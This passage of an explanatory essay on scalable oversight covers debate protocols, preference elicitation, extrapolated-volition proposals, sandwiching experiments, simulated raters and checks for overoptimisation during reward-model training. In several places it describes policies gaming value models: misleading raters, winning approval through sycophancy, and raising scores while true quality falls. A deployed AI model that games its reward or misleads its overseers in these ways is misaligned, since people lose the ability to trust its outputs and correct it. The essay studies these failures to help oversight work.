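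*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes that restriction an explicit rule. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the defender says that 66 do, but the claim is actually false, at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or not support it, so an attacker who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding such a paper. If the defender says that exactly 50 support it, a single bad paper could reverse the result, and the attacker might have to check all 50. The rule lets the attacker win by showing that the argument is this sensitive.

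The attacker can repeat the process at each level, so across three levels a single pass has at least a one in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check. About 190 passes would give a 95% chance of catching the defender, whereas the full argument could contain 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

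This guarantee holds whichever sub-claims are false, so it does not require their errors to be independent. It answers part of the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, although Li and colleagues did not write it as a reply. But it assumes that both sides have agreed on the right rule for combining sub-claims, and that people judge the final claims correctly. If 66 studies all use the same faulty census and the judge trusts that census, all of them will pass. And if the 66 studies should count as one piece of evidence, a majority vote is the wrong rule.

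A guarantee about the best strategy also doesn't ensure that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Guan and Hou tried to train models to follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol on questions about long stories. The attacker's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the defender's sub-claims often had little to do with the original claim. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

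### Choosing the step that a person checks

Dividing a question creates more queries than people can answer, so the system can use active learning to choose which sub-question or disputed step to send to a person. The same selection rules apply as for comparisons. Selecting by expected value of information, for example, would mean checking a doubtful traffic forecast that could reverse the decision on the plan rather than asking where residents want a new park.

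The system also needs to account for errors that reviewers share. In the example of the ten reviewers with a common blind spot, suppose an eleventh reviewer also finds no flaw. If that reviewer has the same blind spot, the chance of a flaw stays at 33%. If the reviewer misses flaws just as often but for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to 20%. A system that treated the first ten reviews as independent would put the chance at 0.1% and would have no reason to request another review.

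Debaters also influence which step the judge checks, and each gains by steering the dispute towards a step that the judge will get wrong in its favour. A separate selection rule could counteract this by sending some steps to a different judge or choosing a few at random. The rule would have to avoid breaking the protocol, because the guarantee that Li and colleagues prove depends on how the attacker picks sub-claims.

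Asghari and colleagues, whose experiment on choosing comparisons appeared earlier, suggest that when answers become too complex to compare directly, a person could check an AI-written reason for preferring one of them. For example, the reason might be that plan A keeps the clinic open without raising taxes. The resident can check this against the budget, and the result would give a value model more information than the resident's preference for plan A alone. They propose combining such queries with their method for choosing informative ones, and mention debate as an example of this kind of feedback.

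A reason can be true and still not justify the preference. For example, plan A may keep the clinic open but leave the town with a debt that the stated reason omits. Checking a single reason is also closer to consultancy than to debate. In the experiment on false trust described earlier, one-sided explanations led people to accept wrong answers. Also showing people the best reason against plan A would reduce this risk, if the critic can find it.

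Asghari and colleagues did not test the combination but suggest it as future work. None of the debate experiments described here used a value model's uncertainty to decide which step a person should check. The closest is Guan and Hou's, in which the defender chose the sub-claim where it thought the attacker's probability was most wrong. Language models stood in for the human judge, and the defender did not learn to choose well.

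## Questions on which human values give no settled answer

Some questions stay open even for a person who has every relevant fact. Debate and AI assistants help people who lack facts but would know what they want once they had them. For example, a resident who learns that a plan would bankrupt the town will reject it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the easier case with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew, so a friend can safely say that he wants box B.

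In the harder case, technicians can copy a person's mind into a computer. A town of 1,000 people shares out a fund equally, and one resident makes 1,000 copies of herself. She and her copies receive just over half of the fund if each counts as a person, but only a thousandth if they all count as one. A rater might first ask whether the copies are conscious and how quickly their lives diverge. Even with the answers, the rater could still be unsure whether 1,000 nearly identical minds deserve 1,000 shares, because people have never had to decide such a thing.

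Yudkowsky uses three terms for what makes a person's deeper wishes hard to state. *Spread* means the wishes could turn out in several ways. *Muddle* means they contradict one another, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as they are now. Fred's wish for box B has almost none of these, while a wish about copied minds could have all three. Yet a rater who has to answer will do so about either wish, and the value model learns from both answers in the same way.

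### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would predict how people's wishes would change under those conditions, then act where the predicted wishes agree.

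Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the appeal by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built such a system. They might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have had to live with that goal. The Greeks would have done better to give the system a question whose answer could improve as people learned more.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts with 80% confidence that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but not to fill people's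 lives with it.

Where the predictions diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. An early version that found too much spread or muddle would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. The system might stop someone from making a billion copies of themselves before people had decided how to count the copies, but it would not choose the counting rule.

Nobody knows how to build this. Yudkowsky thought it could not be done with ordinary programming, and Arbital describes it as far too difficult a goal for a first powerful AI. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, partly because he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world to live in. The proposal gives no way to collect labels for its target, since raters can't report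 conclusions they have not yet reached.

### Which ideal version of a person?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. The view appeals to him because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without assuming that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. His main objection is that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different values.

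One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who has not read the novel may call this change brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading it. The idealised altruist's values therefore depend heavily on whether they have read it, and there is no independent truth about the altruist's values that settles which version is right.

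Requiring the idealised person to know everything may not help, because the order in which they learn it could matter. One version of a rater might first imagine life as one of the copies and conclude that each copy deserves a share. Another might first study how a rich person could win elections by copying herself and conclude that the copies should share one vote. Each could then learn everything the other knows and still disagree, by fitting it into the view they already hold.

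Somebody also has to choose the reflection procedure. People's present attitudes are a doubtful guide, since they conflict and may contain the mistakes that reflection should correct. Letting the idealised person choose is circular, because the procedure shapes that person's judgement. Even a procedure that turned people into paperclip maximisers would leave them approving of it.

Even if every procedure led to the same values, Carlsmith doubts that those values would bind anyone. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, because what he would value under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

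Carlsmith replies that the procedures may converge after all, and that where they don't, partial agreement may be enough. For example, almost every plausible version of him would consider it a mistake to spend its resources on torturing cats. He also suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whose opinions carry weight but don't settle the matter. Another of his suggestions is that people improve themselves in small steps, approving each one. Rest, time and safety are easy to approve, but after a few such steps people again face hard choices about how to reflect.

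These replies work best for questions that Yudkowsky's proposal already handled well. They support a system that refuses to torture cats, but they help little in deciding how to count copied minds, where reasonable ways of reflecting could lead to different answers.

### A record of what people find wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes. They would rather write down what people care about in a form anyone can inspect. Their *moral graph* records which values people consider wiser than others, and in which situations.

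A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks a participant how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It summarises the answers as a value, such as helping the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda.

GPT-4 then writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether each person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. The researchers use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.

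They rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's rank. A simple count of votes for D would ignore that judgement.

They tried the process on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. As the researchers added more judgements, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

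The high approval shows that people accepted the process, but not that the top values were wise. The arrows also depend on stories that GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing an equally convincing story for the reverse change and showing it to other participants. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would mostly measure how persuasive GPT-4's stories are.

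The researchers also tested whether values carry over to new questions. Participants endorsed values from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from the other two questions 38.3% of the time. But the software had picked values similar to each participant's own, so the result is little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

Copied minds would be a much harder test. Nobody has learned from living among copies, though people might draw on what they know about twins or fair elections. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the graph may do poorly where no human has become wise. They hope a more capable AI could propose new values and arrows for people to check. People would then have to judge a persuasive case for a value none of them had lived by.

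### Asking questions that prompt reflection

A more modest target is the judgement a person reaches after guided reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research suggesting that people construct their preferences when they face an unfamiliar choice. The paper's system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, combines active learning with prompts to reflect.

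The user first names a value, such as respect. The system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical one from each. The user explains whether the behaviour is respectful, and a language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others to consider. After replying, the user can revise the earlier explanations. The system then asks about the recording with the highest uncertainty,

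$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|,$$

where the two probabilities are those that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The same language model, prompted with the whole conversation, serves as that user's value model.

Like predictive entropy, this rule doesn't distinguish a lack of data from a real tie. That may matter less here, since a question the user is torn about could be a good one for making them think.

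In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent collecting apples was respectful towards its neighbours, who each owned an orchard. In the second, nine people decided whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. The table compares the system with a version without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person. The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing scores 50%.

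| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

People had very different ideas of respect. They used 12 features between them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants used the same set. This explains why a single network for everyone did no better than chance. People agreed more about the car, and the networks did better than the dialogue in that case.

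The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it took an average of 16 and 18 minutes respectively. At the participants' pace, labelling 30 scenarios would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For the car dilemmas, simple labels therefore gave a more accurate value model in less than half the time.

The studies didn't compare chosen questions with random ones, so they can't show whether active learning helped. Blair and colleagues also didn't train an agent with the resulting value models.

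### Revealing values or shaping them

The participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if the dialogue had changed someone's idea of respect, their labels reflected the new idea. A value model trained on what that person said before the change would lose accuracy even if it had captured the old idea perfectly.

This may have happened in the first study. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant, and seven of the 21 revised their explanations. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account with the same accuracy figures, describes the comparison method as using only what people said before they reflected. The 2025 paper describes it as also using the later questions about uncertain cases. If the earlier description is right,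 the reflective system had more information than the comparison method, as well as more recent views.

The car study offers some evidence that the dialogue also helped people express values they already held. Only one of the nine participants revised their explanations, yet the dialogue improved prediction accuracy by 12 percentage points. But each participant's test had only 20 scenarios, so the gain amounts to between two and three more correct predictions per person.

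An experiment could better separate the two effects. Researchers could collect labels before and after the dialogue, and assign the suggestions at random. Half of the participants might hear that a respectful agent picks up litter, and the other half that it keeps its distance. If both groups ended up with the same mix of views, the suggestions would probably have helped people notice what they already cared about. If each group moved towards the suggestion it heard, the system would have shaped their answers. Testing everyone again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

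A lasting change could still be either insight or manipulation. People's later approval can't settle which it was, just as the contentment of paperclip maximisers doesn't vindicate the procedure that produced them. A better clue is whether the change depended on the content of the suggestion. If a system could persuade people of any view equally well, its success on one view would be no reason to trust that view. Carlsmith notes that even this test has exceptions, since people would have grown attached to a different home town if they had been born there, and few would call that attachment brainwashing.

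### Are people the authority on their own values?

Some researchers argue that AI can never fully replace people's answers, because a human value is by definition something that humans hold. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action does not fit human values. On this view, AI may become very good at predicting what people want in familiar situations, but people's values keep changing, and new situations require new answers from people.

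Critics reply that a person's answer does not directly reveal their values. People answer differently in different settings, and sometimes reject their own answer when asked whether it was a good one. They may prefer to leave a question to some other process, including an AI. A capable system could also predict what a committee would decide after careful deliberation. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet, and nobody could manipulate its members.

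Defenders of human authority answer that somebody has to check whether the prediction is accurate. An AI that behaves well in tests might behave differently afterwards, so they would keep people involved in training and monitoring. They accept that snap judgements are unreliable, and suggest deliberation among people from different backgrounds, with AI helping them find inconsistencies.

Both sides are partly right. The definition gives people the final say over what counts as a human value, but it doesn't make any particular answer correct. Fred has authority over whether he wants a diamond, but he is still wrong about the box. On questions where people would reach a stable conclusion, a system could predict it, and developers could convene real committees to check a sample of its predictions.

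Predicting a committee's conclusion is less useful if the conclusion depends on the procedure the committee follows. Suppose a perfect predictor shows that a committee will count each copy of a mind separately if it hears from a copy first, but will count all the copies as one if it hears from a voter first. The developer still has no answer, because someone has to decide who speaks first, or that neither result should be treated as final.

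### When the questions change the answers

Active learning normally treats each answer as evidence of a preference that existed before the question was asked. If answering partly creates the preference, the rule for selecting questions affects what the value model eventually learns, as well as how fast it learns.

The choice of questions can change the ranking a learner infers, even when a person's answers never change. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have found circular preferences like this. A learner that asks about the first two pairs will rank onions top and mushrooms bottom. It will then not ask about mushrooms and onions, because it can predict that answer most confidently. A learner that starts with the last two pairs will rank pineapple top instead.

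Asking about all three pairs reveals the circular preference but doesn't resolve it. The Bradley-Terry formula would give all three toppings the same score and predict an even split on every pair, even though the person always makes the same choice on each pair. Arbital suggests offering all three toppings at once, or explaining the circularity and asking what the person would like done about it. If the reply depends heavily on the explanation, the helper can let the person choose their own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

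A larger problem arises when giving an answer makes a rater more likely to give it again. Suppose a rater starts with one consideration on each side of the question about copied minds. The chance of each answer equals the share of considerations that favour it, and each answer brings to mind another consideration in its favour. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After 100 questions, the number of answers in favour of counting each copy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The chance that at least 80 answers are on the same side is 42%, compared with about one in a billion for a rater who stays evenly divided.

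If 80 of a rater's 100 answers favored one side, a value model trained on them would estimate a fairly strong preference, with a standard error of only 4 percentage points. It would also predict the rater's next answers well. But if the questioning were restarted from the beginning, the same rater could end up strongly favoring the other side.

The framing of the first question can have a lasting effect on such a rater. If it leads the rater to answer in favour of counting each copy, the expected long-run share of such answers rises from 50% to 67%, and if it leads to the opposite answer, the share falls to 33%. An active learner that asks everyone the same first question, because it seems the most informative, could push a whole population in one direction. Adding raters would reduce the value model's uncertainty without removing the bias.

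The usual measures of success could make this worse. If a developer tunes the rule for selecting questions so that the value model becomes accurate quickly, the rule may favour leading questions, because they can harden people's views and make their answers easier to predict. Part of the model's accuracy would then come from the questions having shifted people's views towards its predictions.

A developer can look for these effects by randomly varying the order and wording of questions between raters. If the groups reach similar views, the order probably did little harm. If they differ, the developer shouldn't treat the average answer as a settled preference. The system can favour actions that people could later reverse, much as Yudkowsky wanted a system to leave options open where predictions diverge. It can also show raters the main considerations on each side first, and let them see how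 other orders changed people's answers. Raters may still disagree about which order is fair, and random assignment can't resolve that disagreement.

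## Testing the value model where the right answers are unknown

Suppose an official has to decide whether a town may use an AI planner trained against a value model. Nobody knows the right answers to the hardest questions, so the official can't check the model's scores against them. The official can still ask whether the same kind of supervision works on questions that experts can answer, how reliable the raters are, and whether further training is likely to help or harm.

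### Sandwiching

In a *sandwiching* experiment, people who can't judge a model's answers unaided try to supervise it on questions that experts can judge. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts may use any method, including help from the model, but they may not consult the experts or their writings. The experts score the result only at the end. If the non-experts come close to what expert supervision would have achieved, their method may also work where there are no experts.

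Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. One of Cotra's examples was getting sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment. Participants answered either specialist exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They worked alone or with a chatbot that often made mistakes.

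| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participant with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Talking to the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. These figures come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had outperformed the model unaided. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not have, although accuracy hardly improved over the course of the task.

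On the exam questions, the participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time.

In the more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts specify websites. A user starts with a single sentence, such as a request for a recipe-sharing platform. The system splits the job into small decisions and asks about each, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". The score is the share of requirements in a hidden target document that the finished specification meets. With GPT-5 writing the specification, the score was 67%, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with no conversation.

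In most of these tests, a language model played the user, with the hidden target in its prompt, so it could state the preferences in that target whenever the system asked. A real user may never have thought about how the site should handle refunds. A second language model did most of the scoring. Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller checks with human users and human judges.

### A gap in knowledge is not a gap in values

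The non-experts in Bowman and colleagues' experiment lacked the experts' knowledge but agreed with them about what would count as a right answer. Their success is evidence that people can get reliable facts out of a model that knows more than they do, but it does not show that the same method would preserve their values.

Suppose a town's residents prefer low houses and its planners prefer tall blocks, and both groups know what each would cost. A method that led residents to the planners' verdict would get a perfect score in a sandwiching test, even though it had replaced the residents' values with the planners'. Researchers could check whether a disagreement comes from a difference in knowledge or in values by giving the residents everything the planners know. If the two groups still disagree, the planners' answers are the wrong standard.

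Sandwiching also cannot test questions that are beyond every expert. Success in medicine, law and software would make success elsewhere more plausible, but in all three fields somebody could have caught the mistakes. Nobody trained a policy on the participants' verdicts in the 2022 experiment, so it did not show whether the method would hold up under optimisation. Ye and Benton did train policies, using an approach they also call sandwiching, but their expert supplied labels throughout training. Their results therefore show how much a developer can do with a limited supply of expert labels, but leave open whether training would work without any.

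### How far to trust a simulated rater

Many experiments in this field use a language model in place of human raters. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this substitution on 530 people from 52 countries. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o simulated each participant from the person's demographic details and their own statement of their values.

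The simulated participants closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four models, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. However, a high correlation across only four models is weak evidence of accuracy in close contests, and the version that scored 0.99 put the top two models in the wrong order. The simulated participants did much worse at predicting individuals. Shown a person's four conversations, the simulator picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

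Simulated raters also have biases that people lack. When the simulator held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%. People chose the model in each position as best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order, which stops the bias from favouring one model but leaves a lot of noise in each judgement. Better simulators are possible. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained for the task matched real users' ratings of 909 conversations more closely than prompted ones did.

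In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. A model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. This favourable result doesn't mean that the judge was better than the experts, because a judge that usually predicts the majority view would score about the same, whether or not the majority is right. For example, if 70% of experts prefer one report in every pair, two random experts agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. The result also rests on only ten pairs.

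Before relying on an automated judge, the official can ask for the two tests in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). The first checks whether experts apply the standard consistently, and the second checks whether the judge reproduces their labels on answers it has not seen. Comparing automated judges with one another cannot replace these tests because, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) acknowledges, it cannot show that any of the judges is correct. A simulator can sound like a person and still choose differently, so people's inability to tell its answers from human ones does not prove that it is valid, though some researchers offer this as proof, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026).

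### Fatigue, changes of mind and lopsided mistakes

Unlike a model with fixed weights, people become less careful as they judge more pairs. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three native speakers of Setswana who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because agreement was also much lower on tweets that the three had labelled more than a day apart. Judging sentiment is also a different task from stating a preference.

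People change their minds, too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability $q$ each time. The two reports then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68,$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. A perfect model of these people's stable preferences would therefore agree with only 80% of their answers. For strong preferences, which people repeated 73.9% of the time, the limit is about 85%. A language model asked to predict strong preferences managed 59.6%, so the raters' inconsistency explains only part of its errors.

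Simulations often treat human mistakes as random, as when Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, but real mistakes can be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing them may not improve the labels, because a rater who calls everything extremely harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better value models.

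Simulated raters are therefore most useful for ruling out methods that fail even when raters never tire. If two methods perform similarly, a developer should repeat the comparison with human raters and ask them some of the questions twice.

### Predicting whether more training will help

A developer with some trustworthy judgements of the current policy's outputs can estimate whether further training against the value model would raise the true reward. Ye and Benton derive a statistic for this. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward. The average true reward is

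$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big].$$

Training makes an answer more likely if the value model scores it above the other answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores it below them. This relative score is called the answer's *advantage*, $A(x,y)$. In its simplest form, it is the answer's score minus the average score for that prompt. To a first approximation, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes each probability by

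$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y).$$

Putting this change into the formula for $J$ gives

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)\,A(x,y)].$$

The true reward should therefore change in proportion to the average product of true reward and advantage. Suppose the value model scores four equally likely answers 8, 7, 6 and 5. The average score is 6.5, so the advantages are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The table shows the statistic for two possible sets of true rewards.

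| Advantage | True reward, case 1 | Product | True reward, case 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70 | 105 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 50 | −25 | 60 | −30 |
| −1.5 | 40 | −60 | 70 | −105 |
| Average | 55 | **12.5** | 55 | **−10** |

In case 1, the value model ranks the answers correctly and the statistic is +12.5. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes the four probabilities from 25% each to 28.75%, 26.25%, 23.75% and 21.25%, which raises the average true reward from 55 to 56.25. In case 2, the statistic is −10, so the same step lowers the average to 54. Because the advantages for a prompt add up to zero, a judge who gave every answer 20 more points would produce the same result.

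Ye and Benton mostly track a correlation, which is the average product divided by the spreads of the advantages and the true rewards. It is 1 in case 1 and −0.8 in case 2. They found that measuring it with little noise takes on the order of 1,000 judged outputs, and used 800 for stories (16 answers to each of 50 prompts) and 960 for research plans. With 100 independent outputs, a weak correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the typical variation they saw between grading prompts.

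The statistic was useful for choosing between value models made in similar ways, since those with higher correlations usually trained better policies. It was much less reliable for predicting whether the expert's scores would rise or fall. In some later rounds, the scores fell even though the correlation was positive. A version calculated from the training gradients almost always predicted gains, even while the expert's scores were falling. Around step 560 of one story-writing run, it predicted a much smaller fall than actually happened. Ye and Benton suspect that the approximation misses sudden collapses, such as when stories become incoherent or far too long. A positive value is therefore only weak evidence that continuing is safe, though a negative value is a good reason to stop.

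The calculation also needs true rewards, which Ye and Benton took from a stronger language model. If the judgements come from people whom the policy has misled, the statistic predicts how much their approval will rise. A policy that steals restaurant reservations could therefore keep improving by this measure.

### Planted questions

Developers can also hide questions with known answers among the real ones. They might take a sound development plan, change one figure so that the town can no longer afford the loan, and check that the value model scores the altered plan lower. Both versions are equally well written, so a value model that rewards only good writing will fail. If the model ranks 300 such pairs without a mistake, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate on pairs of that kind is below 1%.

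The same method can test the raters. In *EduPanel*, the study of teaching videos described earlier, the 12 experts knew that the assistant could make mistakes but not that anyone had planted some. A developer can use the share of planted errors that raters catch to estimate how many real errors they miss. If raters find 22 real errors and catch 44% of planted ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 28. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. *EduPanel*'s planted scores were all at least two points off, so its experts probably missed smaller real errors more often.

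The rules of such a test can affect its result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people review court cases with or without an AI assistant and compared their decisions with known answers. Participants had ten minutes per case. Any requirement they had not reached by then counted as satisfied, so running out of time looked the same as approval. An official who wants to know how many bad plans get through should have unfinished reviews counted separately.

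Planted questions cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. They are also a poor test of overoptimisation if the developer plants them only in ordinary outputs, so the developer should also plant some in the outputs that the value model scores highest. Anthropic suggests building testbeds with a known true reward, where researchers can study a training signal with systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit. Before relying on the proposed checks elsewhere, an official could ask whether they had caught such errors in a testbed.

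### Answers that arrive later

A developer can test a value model on forecasts that can be checked later. For example, nobody can be sure today how many people will use a new bus line, but in a year the town can count them. The developer can save the model's scores for many competing forecasts and then see whether the high-scoring ones were more accurate. None of the studies described here tested a value model this way.

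*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that late results are hard to use for judging raters because the finished model's performance reflects many people's work and a good deal of noise. Results are also an unreliable way to judge a town's plans, since a recession can ruin a good one. The town also sees results only for the plans it carries out, so if it builds only what the value model scores highly, it never learns whether the rejected plans would have done better. Trying a few low-scoring plans, chosen at random from those that would be cheap to reverse, would give it some evidence.

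By the time the results arrive, the developer will probably have refitted the value model several times. The current version can score the old forecasts again, provided that its training data don't include the outcomes. A passenger count can show that a forecast was right, but not that the bus line was worth building. A quicker check is to ask users to judge again once they know more, for example after they learn how the assistant got their table.

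### Capability tests beside preference scores

Preference scores can rise even when a model changes in ways nobody wanted. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the models that had received extra training on human preferences, but those models also wrote longer answers and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. People gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers allowed for length, so a preference test alone would have shown only an improvement. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, described earlier, some policies lost general ability while raters still favoured them.

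Developers should therefore run a fixed set of other tests at every checkpoint. Some can measure accuracy in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Others can target faults that raters tend to reward, for example by stating a false belief and counting how often the policy agrees with it. A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point drop may be due to chance and is not yet a warning.

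### When to stop

The official and the developer should agree on stopping rules before training begins, when neither has a promising score to protect. Any of the following should stop optimisation until the developer has examined new outputs and, if necessary, gone back to an earlier checkpoint:

- The most trusted judge's average score has dropped by a standard deviation or more since the last checkpoint, which is the limit Ye and Benton used in their prompt-based runs.
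- The average product of true reward and advantage is negative on about 1,000 newly judged outputs.
- The value model gives almost every answer a top score.
- Answers suddenly become much longer, switch language, come back empty or all look alike.
- The value model or the raters start to approve planted errors that they used to catch.
- Capability falls, or agreement with false claims rises, by more than chance would explain, while preference scores keep going up.
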